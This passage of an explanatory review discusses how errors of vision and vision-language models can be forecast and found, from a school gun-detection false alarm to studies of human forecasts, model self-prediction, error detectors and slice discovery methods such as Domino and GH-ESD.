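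The cause is disputed. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way the student held it. A month later, The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education had concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand triggered the alert, not the packet. The dispute matters for predicting other false alerts, because other shiny packets are a risk if the colouring matters, whereas a phone held at the hip could have the same effect if the hand matters. Running the system on copies of the image with the packet removed or the hand moved could show which explanation is right, but Omnilert has declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy.

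People outside the company also cannot trace the error to web-scale training. Omnilert says that its training data is "hand-curated" and that it prefers quality to quantity. According to press coverage, the data has included simulations from video game software, scenes from action films and thousands of hours of video of employees holding toy or real guns. These descriptions suggest a smaller, specialised collection, but they do not show whether the company started from a model trained by someone else on web data. The case is an example of how errors come to light, but it is not evidence of what web-scale vision models get wrong.

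According to the inspector general's report, staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The students' lawyer, quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*, puts the number of false alerts in the county at 12 a day. With 9,500 cameras, that would be about one false alert per camera every two years. Nearly every alert can be false even if the system very rarely errs on any one camera, because guns in schools are rarer still. Omnilert says it designed the system to flag anything that could be a firearm, since missing a real one would be worse. Frequent false alarms were a predictable result of that choice, though this particular one was not.

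The inspector general found no bias because, according to The Baltimore Banner, the software does not consider race or gender. The software could still flag Black students more often, as the student's family suspects. Testing this would require comparing the number of false alerts for each group with how often its members appear on camera.

The figures also omit guns that the system missed. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review* mentions that the same product did not detect a gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. But that gun was hidden, and a vision model could not have recognised it if it was not visible to any camera.

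Lists of incidents cannot fill such gaps, because the number of entries depends on which errors had visible consequences and which ones reporters heard about. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, has an entry for Kenwood and one for a false gun alert at Parkville High School the following month. The Kenwood alert became news because armed officers arrived, while staff dealt with thousands of other alerts without any publicity.

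## Can people, models or error detectors forecast the mistakes?

Researchers have tested four predictors of a vision model's mistakes: people, the model itself, the results of earlier models, and networks that learn to detect another network's errors. Each uses different information and predicts something different, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | What it has before it forecasts | What it forecasts |
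|---|---|---|
| A person | The photograph, but no model's answer | Whether and how machines will mislabel it |
| A VLM, about itself | A description of a kind of task and two example questions | Its own accuracy on that kind of task |
| Earlier models' results | Their right and wrong answers on every test image, and the new model's answers on a few | Whether the new model will get each remaining image right |
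| A trained error detector | The model's internal representation of the photograph, and many past answers marked right or wrong | Whether the answer for this photograph is wrong |

### People looking at photographs

In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) asked people without special knowledge of machine vision to predict its errors. They used natural adversarial examples, which are unedited photographs that many recognition systems get wrong. A system may label a bird casting a shadow as a "sundial", or a straw beach umbrella as a "broom".

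In the first of five experiments, people accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They might have done this just by picking out atypical pictures, so in the next three experiments they had to predict how the machines would misclassify them, and they could do that too. In all four experiments, people chose between two alternatives. In the fifth, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, as they might for someone monitoring a system in use, and people could still anticipate the errors.

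The choice of photographs probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. *Natural Adversarial Examples* introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures selected to make recognition models fail, and reported that DenseNet-121 labelled about 2% of them correctly. A forecaster can predict failure on pictures like these without knowing anything about the particular model, because nearly all models fail on them. The experiments therefore give little evidence about forecasting mistakes on pictures that one model recognises and another does not.

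Errors are also rarer in ordinary use, which makes a flag less likely to be correct. Suppose a person flags 80% of the photographs that a model gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right (invented figures). If the test contains equal numbers of both, four out of five flags are correct. But if the model errs on only 50 of 1,000 photographs, the person flags 40 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950, so only about one flag in six is correct.

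Nartker and colleagues suggest that people can sense how hard a picture is to classify. If so, their forecasts of model errors should get worse where people and models find different pictures hard. Geirhos and colleagues found that models had overtaken people on pictures with noise or false colours, so a person might expect errors there that no longer occur. In Ollikka and colleagues' study, all five networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, an error few people would expect.

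Researchers also disagree about how far this intuition extends to artificial pictures. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures designed to fool networks, including some apparently meaningless patterns. In eight experiments, people picked the network's label over the alternatives. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed earlier data, ran five new experiments and found much weaker agreement. In one experiment, people saw three patterns resembling television static and chose the one that best matched a given category. Their choices agreed with the network's no more often than chance. This is a reason to check how experimenters chose the pictures before relying on human forecasts, though it doesn't refute the result for natural photographs.

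### Models asked about themselves

Users can ask a VLM what it is bad at. Kim and Moon (2026) tested how well this works in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, using 27 open VLMs with 2 to 31 billion parameters and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Kim and Moon sorted 12,855 questions from 19 existing tests into 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects, reading text, judging depth and finding a small detail in a large picture. Before a model answered any questions, they gave it the name of one kind of task, a one-sentence definition and two example questions with their pictures, and asked it to predict what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would answer correctly. They averaged the predictions from three wordings of the prompt and scored them on the 11 kinds of task that ranked models reliably.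 They left out one open model because it failed too often to follow the answer format.

The remaining 26 open models predicted 84% accuracy on average and achieved 72%, and 23 of them overestimated their accuracy. Two of the strongest proprietary models underestimated theirs, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% accuracy on average and achieved 87%. But it predicted its worst result for finding details in large pictures, which was one of its best tasks, where it achieved 94%.

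Kim and Moon compared seven kinds of task in pairs to see whether the models could at least rank them. A prediction counted as correct if the model did worse on the task for which it had predicted lower accuracy, and pairs with a larger gap in accuracy counted for more. In a separate test, they asked each model directly which of the two tasks it would do better on.

| Basis for picking the harder of two kinds of task | Correct |
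|---|---|
| The model's own accuracy predictions | 52% |
| The model's direct choice between the two | 42% |
| The average accuracy of the other open models | 94% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The models' own predictions were hardly better than guessing, and their direct choices were worse. More accurate models did no better at this than less accurate ones. The 52% depends somewhat on the prompt. Other example questions raised it to between 58% and 68%, still far below 94%.

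The 94% comes from much better information than the models had when predicting their own accuracy. Each model had only two examples per task, whereas Kim and Moon knew which test questions the other models had answered correctly. The average works as a forecast because most tasks that are hard for one model are hard for the others. Differences between tasks accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in the models' overall level accounted for another 36%. The remaining 20% came from individual models doing better or worse on a task than these two factors would suggest.

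The average works less well for a model with unusual strengths. It picked the harder task for Claude Haiku 5.5 in only 70% of cases, while the model's own predictions did in 85%. No other proprietary model's own predictions were more accurate than the average. When Kim and Moon asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to choose the harder task directly, it was right only 49% of the time.

### Weaknesses particular to one model

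A model could rank tasks correctly just by repeating what is hard for every model. Kim and Moon therefore used a partial correlation to measure whether its predictions contain anything about the model itself. Let R be the other models' average accuracy on a task. They fitted two straight lines across the 11 kinds of task:

accuracy = α + β × R + e

prediction = α′ + β′ × R + d

The residual e is positive for a task if the model does better than expected from the other models' results. The residual d is positive if the model's prediction is higher than expected from those results. The partial correlation is the correlation between d and e across the 11 tasks. It is zero if the model predicts the same accuracy on every task or if its predictions only follow the other models' average.

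The table shows five of the 11 tasks for GLM-4.6V-Flash, which Kim and Moon chose as a typical open model.

| Task | Accuracy | Others' average | Residual e | Prediction | Residual d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 81% | 72% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Details in large pictures | 76% | 66% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Counting | 77% | 71% | +3 | 87% | +1 |
| Spatial relations | 88% | 86% | −4 | 80% | −3 |
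| Visual mathematics | 52% | 57% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

The partial correlation over all 11 tasks is +0.33, but it depends almost entirely on the text-reading task, where both residuals are large and positive. Without that task, the correlation calculated from the rounded figures is about −0.1. One model's score on 11 tasks is therefore fragile, and the average over many models is better evidence.

That average was +0.12 for the 26 open models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to +0.28. As a check, Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves, and the average fell to −0.01. The difference between the two averages is also too uncertain to rule out zero. These results are at best weak evidence that each model's predictions reflect its own particular weaknesses.

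Models also predicted poorly how picture quality and crowding would affect their accuracy. Every open model lost more accuracy than it had predicted as the number of objects to count rose, and 22 of the 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21–50 objects as for 1–3. For blur and partly hidden objects, most models predicted too large a loss, often down to 0% accuracy, although guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right. Under every condition, the other models' average loss was a better forecast for nearly every model than its own prediction. The predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were almost as good as this average for blur, compression, noise and partly hidden objects.

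### What feedback and training add

Information about past results mainly corrected how high or low the predictions were overall. When Kim and Moon's prompt included 15 of a model's earlier answers, each marked right or wrong, the average error of its accuracy predictions fell from 22 to 12 points. The same answers without the marks reduced the error only to 19 points.

The researchers also fine-tuned three open models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of this training. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Afterwards, their average predictions were within about 2 points of their actual accuracy. But when asked which of two new tasks they would do better on, they were right in only 48% to 68% of cases. Choosing the task on which the other models had the higher average accuracy gave the right answer in 94% to 96%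 of the same cases.

Training a model on a different model's results served as a control. The predictions moved towards the other model's overall accuracy, so a model needs its own results to learn how accurate it is overall. For ranking the tasks, however, another model's results were about as useful as its own, so the three models may have learned which tasks are generally hard rather than which are hard for them.

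Training made the predictions more useful for deciding which questions to pass to a stronger system. Kim and Moon scored this decision from −1 for the worst order of questions to 1 for the best, with 0 for a random order. The three models improved from 0.10 to 0.59 after training on their own results and to 0.49 after training on another model's. For the open models as a group, the order of difficulty given by the other models scored 0.84.

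### The probability of an answer

A VLM assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, as it writes its reply. Kim and Moon found that these probabilities contain information about a model's weaknesses that its stated predictions lack. For each kind of task, they had the model answer five questions without telling it whether it was right. They took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each reply and averaged the results. For example, if a reply has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

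| Signal | Average partial correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy, before answering | +0.12 |
| Confidence stated in words after each answer | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions per task | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 |
| Another model's answer probability | −0.01 |

The five-question signal was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. Using it does not require knowing the correct answers, but someone has to collect five suitable questions and pictures for each task.

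The answer probability probably does better because it comes from working through the pictures in question, while a stated prediction rests on a description and two examples. If a model cannot clearly make out the lettering on a distant sign, it may divide its probability among several readings, leaving the one it chooses with a low probability, though the wording of its reply may not show this. Two results in the table support this explanation. Another model's probabilities on the same questions were no help, so the signal is more than a measure of how hard the questions are. The models' stated confidence was also no better after they had answered the questions than before, so access to the questions was not enough on its own.

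The signal is still weak, because a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, which make up the smaller part of the differences in accuracy. Only two of the six proprietary models returned token probabilities. With five questions per task, the partial correlation was +0.46 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.16 for GPT-6.1 Terra. Several of the tasks, such as visual mathematics and reading charts, have little to do with recognising objects.

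### Ordering images by earlier models' results

The other models' results forecast which kinds of task would be hard, and a similar method can forecast single images. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, call their version Sort & Search. They developed it to save computing time, because testing every new model on millions of images is expensive. It has five steps:

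1. Record which images each earlier model labelled correctly.
2. Sort the images from easy to hard by the number of earlier models that got them right.
3. Test the new model on a small sample of images, evenly spaced along this order.
4. Go through the sample from easy to hard, adding 1 for each correct answer and subtracting 1 for each error. Put a threshold where the running total is highest.
5. Forecast that the new model will get every image before the threshold right and every image after it wrong.

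Putting the threshold at the highest total minimises the number of sampled images on the wrong side. The following invented example has ten images and five earlier models, and the new model is tested on images B, D, F, H and J.

| Image | Earlier models correct | New model's test result | Running total | Forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | | | right | right |
| B | 5 | right | 1 | right | right |
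| C | 4 | | | right | **wrong** |
| D | 4 | right | 2 | right | right |
| E | 3 | | | right | right |
| F | 3 | right | 3 | right | right |
| G | 2 | | | wrong | wrong |
| H | 1 | wrong | 2 | wrong | wrong |
| I | 1 | | | wrong | **right** |
| J | 0 | wrong | 1 | wrong | wrong |

The total peaks at the third of the five tested images, so the threshold goes after F, 60% of the way along the order. The method therefore forecasts an accuracy of 60%, which is exactly right, but its forecasts for C and I are both wrong. Prabhu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model gets the last three of six images right and a forecaster names the first three. The forecaster predicts the correct accuracy, 50%, but is wrong about every image. Prabhu and colleagues therefore score the method by the share of images it forecasts wrongly.

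The method was tested on two collections, one of 1.69 million small pictures in CIFAR-10's ten classes and one of 1.98 million pictures in ImageNet's classes. For the first, it ranked the pictures by difficulty using the results of 6,000 networks, then forecast the results of 25,250 others. For the second, it used 50 networks to forecast the results of 117 others. After a new network had been tested on only 100 images, the method incorrectly forecast its results on 15% to 17% of the images.

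By comparison, a forecaster who knew a network's exact accuracy but nothing about the difficulty of the images was wrong about 40% to 50% of them. That is a low standard, because this forecaster spread the expected errors over the images, and predicting the more common outcome for every image would do better. If the order of the images was arbitrary, the reported rates imply that this rule would be wrong about roughly 28% to 50% of them, still well above 15%.

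Some forecasts are easy because the collections contain trivial and impossible images, on which nearly all models agree. The images in between are harder to forecast, and testing the new model on more images hardly helps with them. Prabhu and colleagues found that the threshold was about as good as it could be after 100 to 1,000 test images, and that nearly all the remaining error came from ranking the images in the same order of difficulty for every model. Kaplun and colleagues' images with falling profiles, such as the Dalmatian with a football, do not fit a single ranking.

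A single order of difficulty is still a reasonable approximation. Prabhu and colleagues compared the results of all 167 ImageNet models and found that every pair was positively correlated, with no clear groups of models that had their own order. Using 50 models instead of 10 to sort the images reduced the error by two points.

The method can also place a new picture in the order, but someone has to label it and run some of the earlier models on it. On the CIFAR-10 collection, 64 of the 31,250 networks were enough to forecast the rest with an error below 15%. Those networks all came from one catalogue of related designs, so they are probably more alike than web-scale models from different companies. Prabhu and colleagues expect the method to work for VLMs but did not test it on them.

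### Detectors that learn from past errors

An error detector is a program that estimates, for each new picture, whether a model's answer is wrong. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* describes an early one, ALERT, which worked from the input picture. For a contrastive image-text model such as CLIP, the simplest detector needs no training. It turns the similarities between a picture and the class names into probabilities:

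p_k = exp(cos(i, t_k) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(i, t_j) / τ)

Here i is the image embedding, t_k is the text embedding of class k, and τ is a constant the model learned in training. The estimated risk of an error is 1 minus the largest of these probabilities. This method, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), misses errors that CLIP makes with high confidence, such as when it labelled an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky".

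*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on CLIP's past answers, each marked right or wrong. The network receives three lists of numbers: the image embedding, the text embedding of the label CLIP chose, and a weighted mixture of the text embeddings of all the candidate labels. The mixture, whose weights are set for each picture by a learned component, gives the network information about rival labels. The network then calculates the risk, between 0 and 1, that CLIP's answer is wrong.

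The usual score for such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 50%. On ImageNet, MCM scored 80.8% and ViLU 89.5%. A version of ViLU that received only the image embedding scored 78.7%, and adding the label CLIP chose raised this to 88.8%. Perhaps the label helps because the detector learned which of CLIP's labels are often wrong. ViLU needed 2.5% of the ImageNet training data, about 32,000 labelled pictures, to overtake MCM.

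ViLU lost most of its advantage on new datasets. Lafon and colleagues trained one version on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web pictures, and applied it to 12 classification datasets without further training. Here they reported a different measure. They set the threshold so that the detector sorts 95% of one group (errors or correct answers) properly, and the score is the share of the other group that it sorts wrongly, so lower is better.

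On this measure, ViLU averaged 68.6% and MCM 70.5%. ViLU had averaged about 30% when Lafon and colleagues trained it separately on each dataset. In their results, the transferred version did worse than MCM on four of the 12 datasets, although they write that it beat MCM on all of them. On pictures of car models, for example, ViLU scored 84.1% and MCM 73.4%. A developer who wants ViLU's full benefit therefore needs labelled errors from the kind of pictures users will send.

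Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, wanted a detector whose warnings people could interpret. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding in terms of a large number of directions, only some of which are active for any one picture. Some directions correspond to recognisable things, such as acoustic guitars or pool tables. The detector works as follows:

1. It takes the embeddings of the different parts of a picture from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder.
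2. The autoencoder calculates how strongly each of 49,152 directions is active in each part. The detector averages these values over the picture and keeps the 300 largest.
3. A small network uses them to sort the picture into one of four groups: a correct answer, an error on an ordinary picture, an error on a damaged picture, or an error on a picture that someone has manipulated to fool the model.

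The autoencoder first learned to reproduce CLIP's embeddings. The small network then learned to sort pictures while the autoencoder stayed fixed, and finally both trained together.

FailSAE had an AUC of 93.9% on CIFAR-10, 85.6% on CIFAR-100 and 81.4% on ImageNet. The best of the four other detectors scored 91.7%, 80.6% and 77.6%. That detector was based on *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, in which Han and Zhang (2025) train a "mentor" network to predict another network's errors. Ma and colleagues did not test ViLU, and their scores are not comparable with ViLU's because they used a different version of CLIP and included damaged and manipulated pictures. FailSAE did less well on other models, with an AUC of about 71% on ImageNet for both SigLIP and a larger CLIP.

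The test pictures were made in much the same way as the training pictures, with four kinds of damage and two kinds of manipulation. The results therefore do not show how well the detector would recognise errors caused by something new, such as fog.

The autoencoder partly shows how CLIP's representation differs when it makes an error. Ma and colleagues looked at the 1,000 directions that were active most often. For correct answers, 703 of these were specific to certain classes, compared with 586 for errors on ordinary pictures. When damage to pictures of sports cars led to errors, a direction associated with two-door convertibles was no longer among the most active. But people found a consistent theme in only about a quarter of the 2,458 directions with the highest average activation.

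ViLU and FailSAE can only flag an error once the picture exists. A company can use these flags to withhold a doubtful label or pass the picture to a person, but a customer can't use them to learn beforehand that the model will have trouble recognising guide canes. A developer could get closer to such a forecast by running a detector on a large collection of unlabelled pictures and checking which objects it flags most often. This would work only if the detector remained reliable on the new collection, and ViLU's results on unfamiliar datasets give reason to doubt that it would.

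## Finding groups of errors in existing images

An error detector flags one photograph at a time, so a developer still has to work out what the flagged photographs have in common. Slice discovery automates part of this work by searching a collection of labelled images for error slices, which are groups of images on which the model does unusually badly. It does not need a list of properties to check, whereas ImageNet-X annotators worked from a fixed list of 16 factors.

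### From errors to a tested description

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on labelled images and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Turn every image into an embedding, so that similar pictures lie close together.
3. Group images that are alike in both their content and the model's errors.
4. Describe in words what the images in each group share.
5. Collect new images that fit the description and check whether the model really does worse on them.

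The last step is necessary because the program chose the images partly for their errors. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. If a program returns only the other 10%, a developer may conclude that the model never recognises a zebra next to a person.

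In an invented example, a model misses 400 of 2,000 bicycles, or 20%. A program sorts the photographs into 20 slices. In one slice of 40 photographs, the model misses 28 bicycles, or 70%, most of them partly behind a person. An engineer writes a description of each slice and collects 50 new photographs that fit each description, 1,000 in all. The table shows the four descriptions with the most errors. The model misses at most 13 bicycles for each of the other 16.

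| Description | Missed, of 50 | Chance of this many or more if the true rate is 20% | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly behind a person | 21 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Lying on the ground | 20 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| At night | 18 | 0.0063 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| On the roof of a car | 16 | 0.031 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |

Because the engineer tested 20 descriptions, the result for night photographs is weaker evidence than it would be by itself. A single description that makes no difference has only a 0.6% chance of producing 18 or more misses. If none of the 20 makes any difference, the chance that at least one produces 18 or more misses is 1 − (1 − 0.0063)²⁰, or about 12%.

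The Bonferroni correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Here it accepts the first two descriptions. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the results from least to most likely under chance and compares the k-th with k × 0.05/20. It accepts everything up to the last result that falls within its limit, here the first three descriptions. It allows more false alarms, but keeps their expected share among the accepted descriptions below 5%. It is often the better choice for an engineer who only wants to know where to collect more pictures.

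Even the best-supported description has an error rate of 42% on new photographs, well below the 70% in the original slice.

### How Domino groups errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe one of the best-known methods. It uses CLIP to turn the images into embeddings and then fits a mixture model, which treats the collection as a blend of several overlapping groups. Each group j has four properties: its share of the collection, p_j; a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings with its own centre and spread, N_j; the probability of each correct label, P_j(y); and the probability of each label that the audited model might give, Q_j(ŷ). The program adjusts all of these to make the following sum as large as possible:

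Σᵢ log Σⱼ p_j × N_j(zᵢ) × [P_j(yᵢ) × Q_j(ŷᵢ)]^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the model's answer. The constant γ sets how much the labels count, and useful slices need an intermediate value. If γ is zero, the program groups pictures only by what they look like. If γ is very large, the program puts all birds that the model mistook for aeroplanes into one group, even if the pictures have nothing else in common.

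To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class. If the class is birds, the subtraction removes what all pictures of birds share and leaves what is particular to those in the slice. Domino then compares the result with the text embeddings of thousands of phrases and outputs the closest phrase.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's error slices, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted some. They created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made one kind of image rare in the training data. In others, they mislabelled many images of one kind or made the correct label correlate with an irrelevant feature. Their method, Domino, found the planted slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked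 the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

The main score in this field is precision-at-10, the share of the ten images most typical of a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice. On photographs with rare or wrongly labelled slices, Domino's mixture model averaged 0.64, about twice the score of the next-best method given the same embeddings. But when the planted error came from a misleading correlation, a much simpler program, which grouped images by their correct label and the vision model's answer, did better.

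For photographs, embeddings from BiT, Google's model trained on labelled images, sometimes worked as well as CLIP's. They scored 9 points lower than CLIP's in tests with simulated errors, but the two did equally well in tests with trained networks. There, both scored nearly 15 points higher than the audited network's own embeddings.

### More errors to find, and rarer ones

Plumb and colleagues tested four methods, including Domino and their own PlaneSpot, on networks with up to three planted blind spots, their term for error slices. They first used drawings of simple shapes, where they could control every property. A method counted as finding a blind spot if it returned at least 80% of the blind spot's images in slices where at least 80% of the images belonged to that blind spot. They then repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds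 to 50%.

| Method | Blind spots found, drawings | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Every method found far fewer blind spots in photographs than in drawings, even though the criterion was easier. Plumb and colleagues also found that performance generally fell when a network had several blind spots or when a blind spot was more specific, such as "elephants with people" instead of "zebras". Many failures on drawings happened because a method merged two blind spots into one slice. A real model probably has many weaknesses, some more specific than others, so the photograph column may still overstate how well the methods would work on one.

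On drawings, only 2% to 9% of the slices returned were false alarms. Nobody could calculate this rate for photographs, because a slice that matches no planted blind spot may reflect a real weakness that nobody planted. The planted blind spots came from deliberately wrong training labels, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find.

Information besides the image can help if it records the relevant property. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended Domino to chest X-rays with written reports and technical data. In one test, the classifier was trained on few side views of enlarged hearts. Precision-at-10 was 0.62 with the images alone and 0.91 with the technical data alone, which record the angle of view. In another test, the failing group was frontal views with many wrong training labels. The technical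 data alone scored 0.36, and more than half of the repeats produced no usable slice.

The failing group made up a fifth of the test images in all of these experiments, far more than a rare failure would in practice. Liu and colleagues attribute the unstable results with wrong labels to the group's small size, since the mixture model is biased towards large groups. Raising the group's share to 30% improved all versions.

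### A direction from correct answers to errors

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, do not divide the images into groups. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images that the audited model got right from those that it got wrong. The boundary is flat, and its equation is

w · z + b = 0

where z is an image's embedding. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points from the errors towards the correct answers. An image with a strongly negative value of w · z + b lies far on the error side. If a simple boundary also separates images that the program has not yet seen, the errors probably have something in common. If it can't, they may have no simple pattern.

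The same direction can rank descriptions. Let r be the text embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", and c that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". The program calculates

(c − r) / ‖c − r‖

which isolates what the moustache adds, and checks how closely it points towards the error side.

In one test, a network learned to classify celebrity portraits as "old" or "young" from pictures in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test set but 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors. In another test, the experimenters removed most pictures of one animal or object from each of 20 groups, for example beavers from the aquatic mammals. The caption for the rare kind ranked first in 80% of the groups, well above guessing, but the program chose from only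 five captions per group, one of which was always correct.

Jain and colleagues also explain why the audited network's embeddings may work badly. A network can memorise the few old women in its training data, so that their embeddings differ from those of the old women in the test data. CLIP has not been trained on those labels and represents both sets in the same way.

A single direction per class is easy to interpret but restrictive. If a model misses bicycles both at night and behind fences, one direction has to combine the two, whereas Domino can return a separate slice for each.

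### Sentences that fit the errors but not the successes

Domino and the direction method need correct labels. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's confidence instead, so its method can also work on unlabelled images. The method separates images into hard ones, on which the model has low confidence, and easy ones, then groups each set by similarity in a CLIP-type embedding space. It matches each hard group with the most similar easy group and selects sentences that fit the hard group better. If both groups show city streets but only the hard one shows rain, the method should choose "taken in rainy weather" over "a street with cars". It places images that the model gets wrong with high confidence among the easy ones.

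The program was tested on models that label every pixel of a street scene. A sentence counted as a correct explanation if the model did worse than average, by a set margin, on the images that fit the sentence. The four measures were the share of chosen sentences that were correct explanations, how many images in the group the chosen sentences fitted, how many of the correct explanations the program found, and how much its list overlapped with the list of correct explanations.

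One model was trained on clear daylight scenes and tested on images that included fog, rain and night. Night was a real weakness, but all three versions of the method that compared hard groups with easy ones missed it, because the nearest easy groups also contained night scenes. The version without the comparison found it. All four versions reported fog as a weakness, although the model's results in fog were not bad enough to pass the margin for counting as one. Csurka and colleagues note that fog and rain came close to that margin, so these were mild false alarms. But a person would also have guessed fog, so an engineer might have accepted the explanation without testing it.

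The program can only choose from the sentences someone gives it. A list built from the names of objects lacked sentences describing weather or light in any detail. A list written by a language model had too many near-synonyms, such as "taken at night", "mesmerizing moonlight" and "miraculous midnight".

### Hypotheses before groups

Most slice discovery methods describe a whole image, but a street scene can contain ten bicycles of which the model misses one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, work with individual objects and reverse the order of the procedure. They first write down possible causes of error and then test each one:

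1. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground".
2. A VLM describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features into more hypotheses.
3. For each object and hypothesis, the VLM answers whether the hypothesis fits. The program converts the VLM's raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1: exp(yes) / [exp(yes) + exp(no)].
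4. The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as this number rises.

In the last step, it sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits a straight line within each of many overlapping stretches of the list, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is more than 0.2. A slope of 0.2 means the error rate rises by 10 percentage points as the score goes from 0.5 to 1. Picking the steepest of many lines makes a hypothesis more likely to pass by chance, especially as a stretch may contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a rank correlation with a significance test and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This worked about as well, so chance slopes do not seem to have affected the result much. The hypothesis "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend.

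To compare methods for finding error slices, three researchers studied the errors of several models on about 12,000 images and defined 21 slices for object detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices and to 21 others for a related task. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, the best earlier method. HiBug2, which tests combinations of tags such as "bicycle" and "partly hidden", returned 3,666 slices, and 36% of them were related to a real one. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, and 74% of them were related to a real one.

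The hypotheses the language model wrote from the task description alone scored 0.62, nearly as much as HiBug2, while those derived from the images scored only 0.21. A language model can therefore name many of the conditions in which a detector performs poorly before seeing any of its errors. But the benchmark favours this kind of forecast, because its slices are those that experts recognised as meaningful, and its makers replaced all other model errors with correct answers. It does not test whether a language model would think of errors that surprise an expert.

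One of the slices, bicycles partly hidden by a person, also helped to improve a detector. Ordinary retraining on bicycle photographs raised the detector's score on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while retraining that gave more weight to this slice raised it to 33.6.

### Slices tied to the model's own concepts

A description of one network's errors based on another network's embeddings may fit the images without identifying the cause of the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "webbed feet" or "medium size", and then predict the label from these predictions alone. An experimenter can switch a concept on or off and see how the label changes.

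CB-SLICE uses this to find the concepts with the most influence on wrongly labelled images. It then groups the errors by the model's predictions for these concepts and names the concepts that define each group. The table compares its precision-at-10 with that of two other methods on the same concept bottleneck models.

| Collection and planted problem | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
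| Birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Blond men and women with heavy make-up (CelebA) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Cats outdoors and dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Sums of two digits, with a misleading colour | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The comparison favours CB-SLICE because the concept lists already included the planted causes, such as the background or the colour red, so the method only had to pick the right concept from a list.

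Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Domino had a perfect score on Waterbirds in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The images searched for errors usually include many birds on the "wrong" background, but Konforti and colleagues took theirs from the training data, where such birds are rare. Their set-up is closer to practice, since a developer who doesn't know about a problem will not have balanced the images to reveal it.

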